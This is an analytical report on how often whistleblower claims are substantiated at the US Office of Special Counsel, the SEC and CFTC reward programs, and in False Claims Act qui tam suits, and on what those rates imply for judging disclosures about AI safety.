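# How often whistleblower claims are substantiated, and what the rates say about AI safety disclosures

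## What a substantiation rate measures

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organization they have inside access to, usually because they work there. Regulators, governments and companies run channels for such reports, and many publish yearly counts of the reports they receive and their outcomes. The substantiation rate, calculated from those counts, is the share of claims that an investigating body finds to be supported.

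Suppose an engineer at an AI company warns that a model is dangerous, while colleagues with the same access stay silent. Their silence is a reason for some caution, because when many people can each act alone, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overrates the case for acting. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Outsiders cannot inspect the model, so they may rely on how such claims usually turn out. But the record gives no single answer. For one US federal program in one year, substantiation rates of 1.2% and 64% are equally correct.

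### The stages of a claim

Most programs handle a claim in five stages: receipt, screening, investigation, finding and sanction. The US Office of Special Counsel (OSC) is a convenient example because it publishes figures for most stages. It is an independent agency with about 123 full-time staff, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*. Its duties include receiving disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger, from current and former federal employees and applicants for federal jobs.

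The standard for filing is low. Under the U.S. Code's *Provisions relating to disclosures of violations of law, gross mismanagement* (2023), the whistleblower must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of a breach of a law or regulation, serious mismanagement or waste of public money, abuse of authority, or a real and specific threat to public health or safety.

Most claims stop at screening. An intake division at the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) closes those that are duplicates, too late or outside OSC's jurisdiction. An attorney then interviews the discloser and reviews the material, and within 45 days OSC must decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information reveals one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. OSC's *What Happens When an Employee Files a Disclosure Claim?* defines a substantial likelihood as a significant probability. OSC wants first-hand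 observation, documents or something equally credible, and it will not rely on speculation or unsupported second-hand information. It does not refer a claim that lacks enough support, even if the discloser is convinced of the wrongdoing.

If a claim passes, OSC refers it to the head of the agency concerned. The agency must investigate and report back within 60 days, unless OSC grants an extension. The report must summarize the evidence, list any violations, and describe any action the agency has taken or plans to take. That action is the sanction stage, and it can be a rule change, discipline for an employee, or a referral to the Attorney General. OSC then checks whether the findings appear reasonable, invites the discloser's comments, and sends the file to the President and the responsible congressional committees.

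In one substantiated case, employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration reported that the agency had labeled active mines in the US Pacific territories "abandoned", which let it avoid legally required inspections. The investigation confirmed this and also found misleading reports to Congress about inspection rates. During the investigation, the Labor Department's inspector general issued an alert about the danger to miners.

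A rate can be calculated at any of these points: the share of claims that pass screening, the share of investigated claims that investigators support, or the share of supported claims that end in discipline. Any of the three could reasonably be called a success rate, so a percentage is of little use unless readers know what it is a percentage of.

### Substantiated, refuted and unresolved

Investigators may substantiate a claim, or refute it by showing that the alleged events did not happen or broke no rule. A claim may also stay unresolved because someone screened it out, the discloser withdrew it, the parties settled, or the case closed without a finding. Readers who see a low substantiation rate may mistake unresolved claims for refuted ones.

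The great majority of claims at OSC go unresolved. *Office of Special Counsel* (2018), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covered both disclosures and complaints about personnel matters from fiscal years 2011 to 2016. At least 80% of case closures had one of three causes: the evidence was too weak to justify going further, OSC lacked jurisdiction, or the person had filed the wrong kind of claim. OSC closes such cases in about a month, according to GAO's *Protecting Federal Whistleblowers* (2018). That report gives an allegation from a federal contractor as an example of a claim outside OSC's jurisdiction, so a contractor's claim can be closed even if it is true.

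When OSC rejects a disclosure for weak evidence, it comes closer to judging the merits, but it is judging only what the discloser could hand over. An investigator with access to the agency's records might have found more evidence or an innocent explanation. OSC can also pass a matter that fails the screen to the agency informally, but its published outcomes appear to cover only the formal reports that agency heads sign.

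OSC's tables divide investigated disclosures into those "substantiated in whole or part" and those "unsubstantiated". The second category includes both claims that investigators disproved and claims they could neither prove nor disprove, so the number of unsubstantiated disclosures is an upper limit on the number disproved.

### Standards of proof

The amount of evidence required depends on the stage and the program. By law, a federal discloser must have reasonable grounds for believing the claim, but the belief can turn out to be wrong. At screening, OSC asks whether an investigation would be substantially likely to support the claim. For a final finding, American civil courts and many workplace investigators use the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard, and a criminal conviction requires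 proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Given the same set of claims, a body with a stricter standard will substantiate fewer of them, even though the number of true claims is the same.

For disclosures to OSC, the statute sets no standard of proof for the investigating agency. The agency must list "any violation or apparent violation", but it decides for itself how sure it has to be. OSC then checks whether the report's findings are credible, consistent and complete in light of what all parties presented. Two agencies could therefore reach opposite findings on equally strong evidence, and OSC could accept both as reasonable.

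### Disclosures and retaliation complaints

Many disclosers later file a retaliation complaint, which alleges that the employer punished them for the disclosure. Winning that complaint does not prove that the whistleblower was right, though it is easy to read it that way, and official reports often print the figures for disclosures and retaliation complaints side by side.

The outcome of a federal employee's retaliation case does not show whether the disclosure was correct, because the law protects anyone who reasonably believed what they disclosed. At a hearing, the employee has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action. The employer can then escape liability with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. An employee can therefore win despite being wrong about the wrongdoing, or lose despite being right,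 for instance because the employer had other good grounds for a dismissal.

OSC investigates claims of retaliation but has no legal authority to investigate disclosures, which other investigators handle. In a retaliation case, it looks for "reasonable grounds to believe" that the employer committed a prohibited personnel practice, a legal category that also includes offenses such as nepotism. In fiscal 2025 it received 6,572 complaints of prohibited personnel practices and negotiated favorable outcomes with agencies in 295 cases, 219 of them about reprisal for whistleblowing. Some of these outcomes are settlements. For example, a chief financial officer alleged that the agency had suspended their security clearance and ended their employment after they complained to its leadership, its inspector general and Congress. The case closed with a $600,000 payment, which is strong evidence that the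 agency wanted to end the dispute but much weaker evidence about what the officer originally reported.

Filers also confuse the two kinds of claim. OSC staff told GAO that many federal workers submitted personnel complaints as disclosures because they did not understand the difference. Staff then closed the disclosure file and opened a new one of the right type. Each misfiled complaint still counted as a disclosure received, though it could not have been substantiated as one. OSC has since adopted a single form for both.

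### The Office of Special Counsel's figures

The table below gives OSC's counts for four fiscal years (ending September 30) and two rates calculated from them. The first rate divides substantiated disclosures by all disclosures received that year. The second divides them by the disclosures with a reported finding of substantiated or unsubstantiated.

| Fiscal year | Received | Referred to agency heads | Agency reports sent on | Substantiated in whole or part | Unsubstantiated | Rate, of received | Rate, of reported findings |
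|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 74 | 45 | 29 | 4.8% | 61% |
| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 70 | 44 | 26 | 3.6% | 63% |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 43 | 34 | 8 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 49 | 30 | 17 | 1.2% | 64% |

In fiscal 2025, agencies substantiated 30 disclosures, which is 1.2% of the 2,535 that OSC received and 64% of the 47 with a reported finding. (OSC sent on 49 reports, but the table gives no finding for two of them. Including those two would put the second rate between 61% and 65%.) Agencies found another 17 disclosures unsubstantiated, or 0.7% of those received. About 98% of disclosures have no finding in either direction, and these counts don't show whether most of them were true or false. The 1.2% rate therefore does not mean that the other 98.8% were false.

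The 64% is limited in a different way, because it covers only claims that OSC had already judged substantially likely to reveal wrongdoing, based on documents and an interview. Neither the 64% nor the 1.2% is a good guide to whether an unscreened claim is true.

Even the 1.2% is an imperfect measure, because investigations are slow and a year's findings mostly concern disclosures received in earlier years. Among referred disclosures that OSC closed in fiscal 2016, GAO found that the median case had been open for 668 days and some for as long as 1,523. GAO also reviewed 71 referrals closed that year, and in none had the agency answered within the 60 days the law allows. If the pace has not changed much, the findings of fiscal 2025 are largely about disclosures from fiscal 2023 or before, when OSC was receiving half as many.

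A better measure would follow one year's disclosures to their outcomes. OSC does not publish one, but its referrals set a rough ceiling on the yield. It referred 23 disclosures in fiscal 2025, or 0.9% of the number received, so the yield will be below 1.2% even if agencies substantiate every one. The same ceiling for fiscal 2022 is 2.9%. These ceilings are rough because one investigation can cover several filings. Over the four years, OSC sent on 236 reports but made only 97 referrals, presumably because it was working through a backlog of older cases.

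Measured against disclosures received, the substantiation rate fell by three quarters between fiscal 2022 and 2025, mostly because the number received nearly tripled. The number substantiated fell by only a third. Screening may also have changed under the load. The Office of Special Counsel's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification and Performance Budget Goals* records a 57% rise in new cases of all kinds during fiscal 2025, while the workforce shrank from 129 to 123. The extra disclosures may have been weaker, or busier attorneys may have referred fewer good ones, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

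There is no such decline among reported findings. The substantiation rate rose to 81% in fiscal 2024 and fell back to 64% the next year, but there were only 8 unsubstantiated disclosures in the first year and 17 in the second, and numbers that small vary by chance. Over the four years combined, 153 of 233 disclosures were substantiated, or 66%.

Two features of the process bias that 66% in opposite directions. The first is that the accused agency investigates itself. OSC strongly recommends that the agency interview the discloser first, but it does not choose the investigator, and the agency head or a delegate signs the result. Agencies have reason to prefer a finding of "unsubstantiated", which would make the published rate too low. OSC's review for reasonableness is a partial safeguard, since OSC can ask for a supplementary report and add critical comments, but the published outcomes still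 come from the agencies' own investigations.

The phrase "in whole or part" also makes the count generous. A disclosure often contains several allegations, and one confirmed allegation is enough for the disclosure to count as substantiated, even if the most serious one was not confirmed. OSC may refer only some of the allegations, so a disclosure substantiated "in whole" can be one whose weaker allegations OSC had already screened out.

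*Whistleblower investigations*, Castellano's database for the news outlet inewsource, lists agencies' findings alongside OSC's ratings of them. Of ten cases in it that closed in August and September 2019, agencies partially substantiated five, fully substantiated none, and found the other five unsubstantiated. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often "in whole or part" means "in part", but it did in all five substantiated cases here. OSC rated two of the ten reports unreasonable, one from each group of five. One entry, for the Navy at Camp Pendleton, combines seven case numbers, apparently all from 2015, under a single finding. The database draws on OSC's public files, which leave out any report with evidence of a crime that the agency has referred to the Attorney General, so some of the gravest confirmed disclosures would be missing from it.

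## Tips to the SEC and other US reward programs

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on US financial markets, received more than ten times as many tips in fiscal 2025 as OSC received disclosures. The SEC pays for useful tips through a program Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to encourage people who know of securities fraud to report it. Anyone may file, and filers have included employees, defrauded investors, short sellers and people with concerns about AI companies.

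The SEC pays an award only if a tip helped it win a case, and many things besides a tip's accuracy affect whether it leads to an award. The ratio of awards to tips, which was well under 1% in fiscal 2025, is therefore a poor guide to how often tipsters are right.

### From tip to award

The Office of Market Intelligence, part of the SEC's enforcement division, sorts every tip, complaint and referral the agency receives, according to a letter from the SEC (2024) to Senator Charles Grassley. In fiscal 2023 the office processed more than 40,000 submissions, and the SEC received 18,354 whistleblower tips. In April 2024 the office had 22 permanent attorneys, three accountants and three market surveillance specialists, not counting support staff. At the 2023 volume, each of those 28 people would have had to process five or six submissions every working day.

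A tip that passes this sorting goes to enforcement staff or to the examiners who inspect regulated firms. They may use it to open a preliminary inquiry or an investigation, or add it to one already under way. Most successful investigations end in an enforcement action. If the sanctions exceed $1 million, the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower posts a notice on its website. Anyone who believes their tip contributed then has 90 days to apply for an award.

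Attorneys in the whistleblower office collect statements from the staff who ran the case and recommend an outcome. A panel of enforcement staff then issues a preliminary decision, and the applicant can ask the panel to reconsider. The SEC's commissioners make the agency's final decision, and an applicant they turn down has 30 days to appeal to a federal court.

A successful applicant receives 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, and the SEC can collect much less than the sanction it imposed. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* describes one whistleblower who helped staff understand complicated transactions and identified key witnesses and documents. The SEC granted the award but paid nothing, because it had collected nothing by the date of the order.

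### Awards, tips and two very busy filers

In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips and granted awards to 48 individuals in 31 enforcement actions. Dividing 48 by 27,000 gives 0.18%. But two people sent about 12,000 of those tips, and excluding their tips leaves about 15,000 and raises the ratio to 0.32%.

The same two people had been filing tips for years. According to *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields, they sent about 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and 14,000 in fiscal 2024, while everyone else together sent about 11,000 each year. The table lists these numbers alongside the SEC's awards.

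| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two filers | From everyone else | Awards | Awards per tip | Awards per tip, without the two filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,210 | – | – | 114 | 0.93% | – |
| 2022 | 12,322 | – | – | 103 | 0.84% | – |
| 2023 | 18,354 | 7,000 | 11,000 | 68 | 0.37% | 0.62% |
| 2024 | 25,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 47 | 0.19% | 0.43% |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 48 | 0.18% | 0.32% |

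(Rounded figures are approximate. The awards for 2021 to 2023 are final orders granting an award, as listed in the SEC's letter. Those for 2024, from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and for 2025 are individuals who received one.)

Awards per tip fell by about four fifths between fiscal 2021 and 2025. A good part of that decline came from the two filers, and most of the rest came from a drop of more than half in the number of awards. Neither is evidence that ordinary tipsters became less accurate.

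The two filers also inflated the program's apparent growth. In its letter to Grassley, the SEC described fiscal 2023 as a year of "unprecedented" public participation, with nearly 50% more tips than the previous record. Without the two filers' tips, about 11,000 remain. That is fewer than the SEC received the year before, so tips from everyone else fell unless the pair were already filing heavily then. The later rise from 11,000 to 15,000 came from other people.

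The subjects of the tips are also hard to interpret. The share alleging market manipulation rose from 24% in fiscal 2023 to 37% in 2024, then fell to 28% in 2025. Arnold & Porter (2024), another law firm, pointed out that the SEC left the two filers' tips in its 2024 breakdown, which inflated whichever category they had picked. Filers choose their own categories, so the percentages describe what they alleged, not what SEC staff found.

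The SEC can permanently bar a person who makes three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. It barred five people in fiscal 2025 and one the year before, but did not state in its report whether the two heavy filers were among the five. These bars are a weak measure of bad tips because the rule applies to claims for award money rather than to tips. A person could send thousands of worthless tips without breaking the rule. Someone could also file an accurate tip about one company and then be barred for claiming a share of penalties against several others.

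### Why the award ratio is not a substantiation rate

The $1 million threshold excludes many correct tips from awards. If a tip exposes a real fraud and the case ends in $900,000 of sanctions, the tipster normally gets nothing. The SEC posted only 201 notices of awardable actions in fiscal 2023. If exactly one tipster had earned an award for each notice, awards would still have equaled only about 1.8% of the tips from people other than the two heavy filers.

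That ceiling changes with enforcement policy. In fiscal 2026, the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The law firm adds that the enforcement division's leaders do not measure success by case counts or dollar amounts. An agency that brings fewer large cases will make fewer awards in later years, however good its tips are.

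Awards also lag tips by years, much as findings lag disclosures at OSC. Even after a case ends, applicants have to wait for an award decision. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022) reports an audit by the SEC's inspector general that found this wait averaged more than a year, down from nearly four years before late 2019. Many of the 48 people who received awards in fiscal 2025 must therefore have filed when the SEC was receiving far fewer tips. Forty-eight awards would be 0.39% of the 12,210 tips received in fiscal 2021.

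The number of awards in a given year depends only loosely on that year's events. In fiscal 2026, the SEC made more than twice as many awards as in the previous year, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, even though it brought fewer enforcement actions. It is more likely that older cases concluded than that tips became twice as accurate in a year.

Awards and tips are also counted differently. The SEC counts each member of a group of joint whistleblowers separately, which is one reason 31 actions can produce 48 recipients. One person may also send several tips about the same fraud, and several people may report it independently. All of those tips would be true, but the SEC rewards only the people whose information made a difference.

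That last requirement disqualifies many accurate tips. The SEC denies an award if staff never used the information, if the tipster had no independent knowledge or analysis, or if the tipster came forward only after investigators had asked about the subject. Information that staff already had usually earns nothing either. Staff can also fail to act on a correct tip, as they did with warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

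All of these gaps make the ratio lower than the share of tips that are true, so 0.32% is best read as a rough lower bound on that share. The published counts don't provide an upper bound because the SEC does not report how many tips it investigated and found to be wrong.

### What it means when the SEC denies an award

The share of award claims granted looks more like a substantiation rate, because it covers only claims that the SEC has decided. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 individuals and denied them to 275, a success rate of about 15%. The rate was higher between October 2020 and April 2024, when 305 of the SEC's 854 final orders on award claims (36%) granted awards. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) counted 17 awards and 84 denials in the first eight months of 2025, with 34 denials and no awards in May and June.

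The 85% of applicants whom the SEC denied in fiscal 2025 were not necessarily wrong about the wrongdoing. Every application concerns a case in which the SEC has already obtained more than $1 million in sanctions, so the SEC is deciding who helped, not whether a violation occurred. If two employees report the same accounting fraud a month apart and investigators build the case on the first report alone, the SEC will deny the second employee's claim even though both were right.

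A denial can also go to someone who never had relevant information. Notices of large cases are public, so a person whose tip concerned a different company can apply for a share of the money. The published denial totals do not separate these applicants from people who were right but late. A rising denial rate could mean more speculative applications, stricter review or faster clearing of weak claims from a backlog.

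### How many tips reach investigators

The share of tips that staff pass on for investigation would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on the size of the eventual penalty or on who gets the credit. The SEC has never published this figure, as law professor Alexander Platt notes in *Going Dark(er)* (2023), a review of the program's annual reports.

The reports for fiscal 2014 to 2021 did give a similar figure, the number of matters that the whistleblower office was tracking because a tip had led staff to open an inquiry or investigation, or because the office had forwarded a tip to staff working on an existing one. The number rose from over 600 in 2014 to over 1,300 in 2021.

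The 1,300 open matters equal 11% of the 12,210 tips received in fiscal 2021, but they had built up over several years, so the yearly rate is lower. If a matter stays open for two to three years, which is only an assumption, about 430 to 650 new ones would open each year. That is roughly 3.5% to 5% of the 2021 tips, or about four to six times that year's award ratio. The true share of tips would be higher if several tips often contributed to one matter.

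Even a precise figure would show only how many tips pass screening, not how many are substantiated. The standard for forwarding a tip may also be lower than OSC's "substantial likelihood" test, so the two agencies' referral rates are not directly comparable.

The estimate cannot be updated in the same way because the SEC dropped the count from its fiscal 2022 report. Platt found that the report also left out five other statistics from earlier editions, including the share of award recipients who were insiders. He considers explanations including a staff shortage, indifference to public accountability and a wish to hide something. He also suggests that the SEC may have found its records unreliable, in which case the earlier counts, including the 1,300, are also doubtful.

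The insider share matters here because an engineer who reports on an employer is an insider, and many SEC tipsters are not. In fiscal 2021, about 60% of award recipients were current or former insiders of the organization they reported. Better Markets (2025), an advocacy group, gives 62% for fiscal 2024. One outsider, the short seller Carson Block, received $14 million in 2022. More than 75% of the insiders who received awards in fiscal 2021 had first raised the problem internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew.

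These percentages cover only award winners. Determining whether insiders are right more often than outsiders would also require the insider share of failed tips, and Platt notes that the SEC does not publish such comparisons. The two groups would win awards at the same rate if insiders sent 60% of all tips, but insiders would win at six times the outsiders' rate if they sent 20%.

### Studies of the tips that succeeded

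Platt sought more detail than the annual reports give by requesting records from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets and runs a similar reward program. The dataset covers every successful whistleblower at both agencies from the programs' start through 2020. Platt compared award recipients who had lawyers with those who did not, and examined which lawyers they used.

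The SEC and CFTC had each made twice as many awards to tipsters with lawyers as to those without, according to Platt's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022). Tipsters with lawyers received five times as much money in total from the SEC as those without, and 28 times as much from the CFTC. About a quarter of the SEC's award money went to clients of lawyers who had once worked there. Platt concludes that the agencies have in effect handed the sorting of tips to a small group of private lawyers.

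The data fit that conclusion, but they could also reflect how lawyers choose cases. Whistleblower lawyers usually take a share of the award instead of an hourly fee, so they have good reason to turn away weak cases. Their clients would then do better even if SEC staff paid no attention to who sent each tip. Separating the two explanations would require comparing tips of similar quality with and without a lawyer, including those that failed. The abstract of the published version of *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* is more careful than the earlier summary in one respect, stating only that tipsters with lawyers "appear to" outperform the rest.

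Whistleblower Network News, an outlet that campaigns for whistleblowers, disputes the study in *FOIA Documents Discredit Articles Attacking SEC Whistleblower Program*, arguing that the same records contradict the charge of outsourcing. The dispute is about how agencies choose among tips, so resolving it would not show how many of the tips they pass over are true.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) starts from cases instead of tips. It combines government data on whistleblowers with the full set of US enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation, meaning false or misleading accounts. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) summarizes an earlier version, which dealt specifically with employee whistleblowers and covered actions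 by the SEC and the Justice Department. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck describes that version's sample as 1,133 firms that faced such actions between 1978 and 2012. Of these, 145 (13%) had at least one whistleblower complaint.

The researchers compared cases with and without a whistleblower, controlling for other factors that affect penalties, such as the number of executives involved. In cases with a whistleblower, firms and employees paid larger penalties, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

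This is good evidence that whistleblowers help regulators, or at least that they appear in the cases that regulators punish most. Employees may be more willing to report serious frauds, which would draw heavy penalties anyway, and statistical controls can remove only differences that researchers can measure. Most of the period also predates the SEC's reward program, so most of the whistleblowers in the sample were not responding to its awards.

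More basically, the sample can't be used to estimate how often whistleblowers are right, because it contains only firms that regulators acted against. The 13% is the share of enforcement cases that had a whistleblower, not the share of whistleblower complaints that held up. Complaints that led to no enforcement action, whether false, unproven or ignored, are missing, so the total number of complaints behind the same 145 firms could have been 200 or 20,000.

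### The commodities and tax programs

In September 2026 the CFTC granted 15 awards worth more than $158 million in total (Fuson, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*, 2026). Two months later it awarded more than $11 million to 14 people (Claims Journal, *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips*, 2026). The average fell from more than $10 million to about $800,000. Since the number of awards was almost the same, the difference reflects how much money was at stake rather than how many tipsters were right.

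Dollar totals are especially misleading at the CFTC because a few awards, and the clients of a few lawyers, account for so much of the money. Platt found that clients of one law firm had received two thirds of the money the agency paid through 2020. Neither of the 2026 announcements is a basis for a success rate, because an award count means little without the number of tips, and a ratio of the two would have the same defects as the SEC's.

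The Internal Revenue Service, whose whistleblower office pays for information about unpaid taxes, publishes its reasons for closing claims. Unlike the SEC's totals, these reasons allow readers to separate claims that auditors examined without finding any tax owing from unresolved claims, such as those closed because the allegation was too vague, the sum was too small or the legal deadline had passed.

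## Lawsuits under the False Claims Act

A person who sends the SEC a tip has to wait for the agency to act, but the False Claims Act lets people who know of fraud against the US government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money it recovers. Such a case is called a qui tam suit, and the person who files it, often a former employee of the defendant, is called the relator.

About 30% of qui tam suits end with the defendant paying something. That is far above the SEC's ratio of awards to tips, but suing takes much more effort than sending a tip, so fewer weak claims are filed. The other 70% were not all wrong, since relators drop many suits before any court examines the facts.

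### From filing to outcome

The act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or knowingly avoids paying money owed to the government. For example, a hospital might bill Medicare for unnecessary admissions, or a contractor might supply military parts that do not meet specifications. Defendants can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

The relator files the complaint under seal, so the court keeps it secret and only the government receives a copy. The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate, according to Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, but courts can grant extensions and the wait is usually far longer. Mayrell (2021), in *Digging Into FCA Stats*, analyzed Justice Department records of suits that ended between January 2009 and June 2020 and found that 41% had stayed under seal for more than two years and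 12% for more than four.

After investigating, the department usually either intervenes and takes over the case, or declines and leaves the relator to continue alone. It can also settle with the defendant or have the suit dismissed. The relator receives 15% to 25% of any recovery if the department intervenes and 25% to 30% if it declines. Once the department has decided, the court unseals the complaint, and the case proceeds like other civil litigation to a settlement, judgment or dismissal. The median suit takes about three years from filing to resolution, according to *What New Data On FCA Enforcement Tells Us* (Mayrell, Windom and Friedman, 2022).

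On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously overturned a ruling that qui tam suits violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause, but it sent two other constitutional objections back to the trial court (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions*, 2026). Similar challenges were pending that month in the Third and Fifth Circuits (Dinsmore, *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*). Three sitting Supreme Court justices have expressed strong skepticism about the suits (Hockeimer, Legendy and colleagues, 2026).

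### What filing costs a relator

A relator faces years of uncertainty. If the department declines to take over the case, the relator must pay for the litigation or find lawyers who will work for a share of the proceeds. Engstrom cites evidence that the department does not always share its findings, so the relator may have to repeat the investigation without the government's powers to obtain documents.

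Relators also risk being identified to their employer, because the court normally unseals the complaint even if they drop the suit early. Engstrom points out that this gives them a strong incentive to continue once they have filed. The risk of exposure probably prolongs some weak suits, and it must deter some people with good evidence from filing.

These costs screen out some claims before anyone counts them. Relators' lawyers, like SEC tipsters' lawyers, have reason to reject weak cases and strong ones about small sums. Potential relators also seem to consider their chances. Heese (2020) found that whistleblowers avoid courts and agencies where the department rarely intervenes. There is no count of the people whom lawyers turned away or who decided not to file. A success rate for suits therefore covers only people who had enough evidence, money at stake and determination to sue, and it is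 probably higher than the rate for everyone who suspects fraud.

### The record year

Relators filed 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, up from the previous record of 980 set the year before. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes more than $5.3 billion of that year's settlements and judgments to qui tam suits, most of them from earlier years. About $2.3 billion of the qui tam money came from declined cases. That share, 43%, was up from 12% in fiscal 2024, according to Giampetruzzi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025*.

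*Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, a review by TAF Coalition, which supports relators, attributes most of the declined-case money to two judgments, $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and $290 million against CVS Caremark. Both defendants appealed, and the government had not collected the money. Without those judgments, declined cases accounted for about $400 million, or 12% of the remaining qui tam total, the same share as the year before, so the larger total does not show that relators working alone had become much more successful.

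The overall total of $6.8 billion, which also includes cases brought without a relator, is almost as concentrated. Six cases made up nearly 60% of it, and three judgments worth more than $2.8 billion were on appeal in January 2026, according to the law firm Covington. Relators' rewards came to only about $330 million, or 6% of the qui tam recoveries, partly because courts had not yet awarded shares of the disputed judgments.

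As with the CFTC's awards, the dollar totals don't show how often claims succeed. Covington notes that the Justice Department left the number of recoveries out of its fiscal 2025 announcement. The department reported 566 settlements and judgments for fiscal 2023, but that count included cases the government brought itself. The best estimates of the success rate come from researchers who obtained the department's case records.

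### How many suits out of 100 succeed

The largest academic study is Engstrom's, which covers about 4,000 unsealed suits filed between 1986 and 2011. The Justice Department intervened in about a quarter of them, though the yearly rate varied between 18% and 34% once the program had matured. The government recovered money in 90% of the cases it joined and about 10% of those it declined.

For 100 suits, the arithmetic is:

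- 25 interventions × 90% = 22.5 recoveries
- 75 declinations × 10% = 7.5 recoveries
- Total: 30 recoveries

Other studies give similar results. Engstrom cites a 2007 study by Christina Broderick in which 73% of all qui tam suits and 92% of declined ones were dismissed, so 27% and 8% were not. Engstrom does not give her sample or period, so her figures are useful mainly as a check. David Kwok's study, which also used government records, found success rates of 95% when the government intervened and 9% when it declined, according to a summary by The Wallace Law Firm.

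The table compares Engstrom's results with two analyses of newer records by lawyers.

| Study | Suits covered | Intervention rate | Recovery after intervention | Recovery after declination | Recovery, all suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | About 4,000, filed 1986–2011 and unsealed | About 25% | 90% | About 10% | 30% (calculated) |
| Mayrell | Resolved January 2009–June 2020 and unsealed | About 25% | 90% | 10% | Just over 25% |
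| Mayrell and colleagues | Resolved January 2017–September 2021 | 28–41% | 91–98% | 9–19% | About 42% (calculated) |

Mayrell's overall rate is a little lower than Engstrom's, though the other percentages match. This is probably because Mayrell's intervention rate leaves out suits that relators dropped before the department made a decision. Engstrom found 312 such suits among his 4,000 cases, or about 8%. If 8 of every 100 suits end that way without payment, the same arithmetic applied to the other 92 gives about 28 recoveries.

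The 42% in the last row needs more caution. It is based on the 36% intervention rate from the final eight months of the data and rough midpoints of 95% and 12% for the two recovery rates. Mayrell and colleagues warn that intervened cases tend to finish sooner than declined ones. A dataset of finished cases can therefore contain too many interventions, and the intervention rate would fall as slower cases ended. Their rate also excludes suits dropped before a decision.

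Success rates do seem to have improved somewhat. In Mayrell's year-by-year figures, the share of suits that ended with a payment rose from 24% in fiscal 2010 to 33% in 2019 and 39% in the first half of 2020. The share of declined cases with a recovery also rose, from 9% to 19% over the decade.

Sealed suits are a bigger problem for the estimate. About 3,000 suits were still under seal when Engstrom collected his data, many because the department was still investigating, and he believes the department intervened in a larger share of the unsealed suits than of all suits. If none of the 3,000 ever produced a payment, the overall rate would fall from 30% to about 17%. That lower limit is pessimistic, since some of the pending suits must have succeeded later. For suits filed up to about 2020, 30% remains a reasonable central estimate, with a plausible range of about 25% to 40%.

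### Does intervention show that a claim is true?

The gap between 90% and 10% looks like strong evidence that the department can tell good claims from bad. Some federal judges have treated a declination as a sign of a weak case. Mayrell, who has worked on the defense side of these cases, argues that the department usually declines for good reason.

Relators' lawyers reply that intervention itself helps a case succeed. The Justice Department can get evidence directly from the agency that lost the money, and a defendant that fights the government may fear a ban from federal contracts, which would ruin many contractors. If the lawyers are right, some claims that the department declined would have succeeded with its help.

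Engstrom used a regression on about 4,300 suits to test what influences the Justice Department's decision to intervene. Holding other factors constant, the department was less likely to intervene when its civil fraud lawyers already had many open cases each. The chance of intervention was about 7 percentage points lower if the defendant was a Fortune 100 company and 8 points lower if it was a top defense contractor. It was 9 points higher if the relator's law firm had filed at least ten earlier suits. Experienced firms may choose better cases, and large companies may attract weaker suits because they have more money. Engstrom could not rule out these explanations because he could not directly observe the quality of each case.

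His most convincing evidence comes from *Killingsworth*, a 1994 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for much of the western US. The court held that the department had an absolute veto over a relator's settlement only if it had already intervened. Afterward, the chance of intervention in that region rose by about 14 percentage points relative to the rest of the country. The ruling gave the department a new reason to join cases but did not affect whether the allegations were true, so at least some interventions must reflect the department's wish to control settlements.

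Engstrom also used the same ruling to test whether the department can judge merit. If it chose cases at random, joining more of them should not change the gap in average recoveries between intervened and declined cases. The gap shrank by about $29 million in the Ninth Circuit compared with elsewhere, as it might if the department had already taken the best cases and was now adding weaker ones. But the effect was not statistically significant when he used the logarithm of recoveries, which reduces the influence of a few huge cases, so this is only modest evidence that the department screens for merit.

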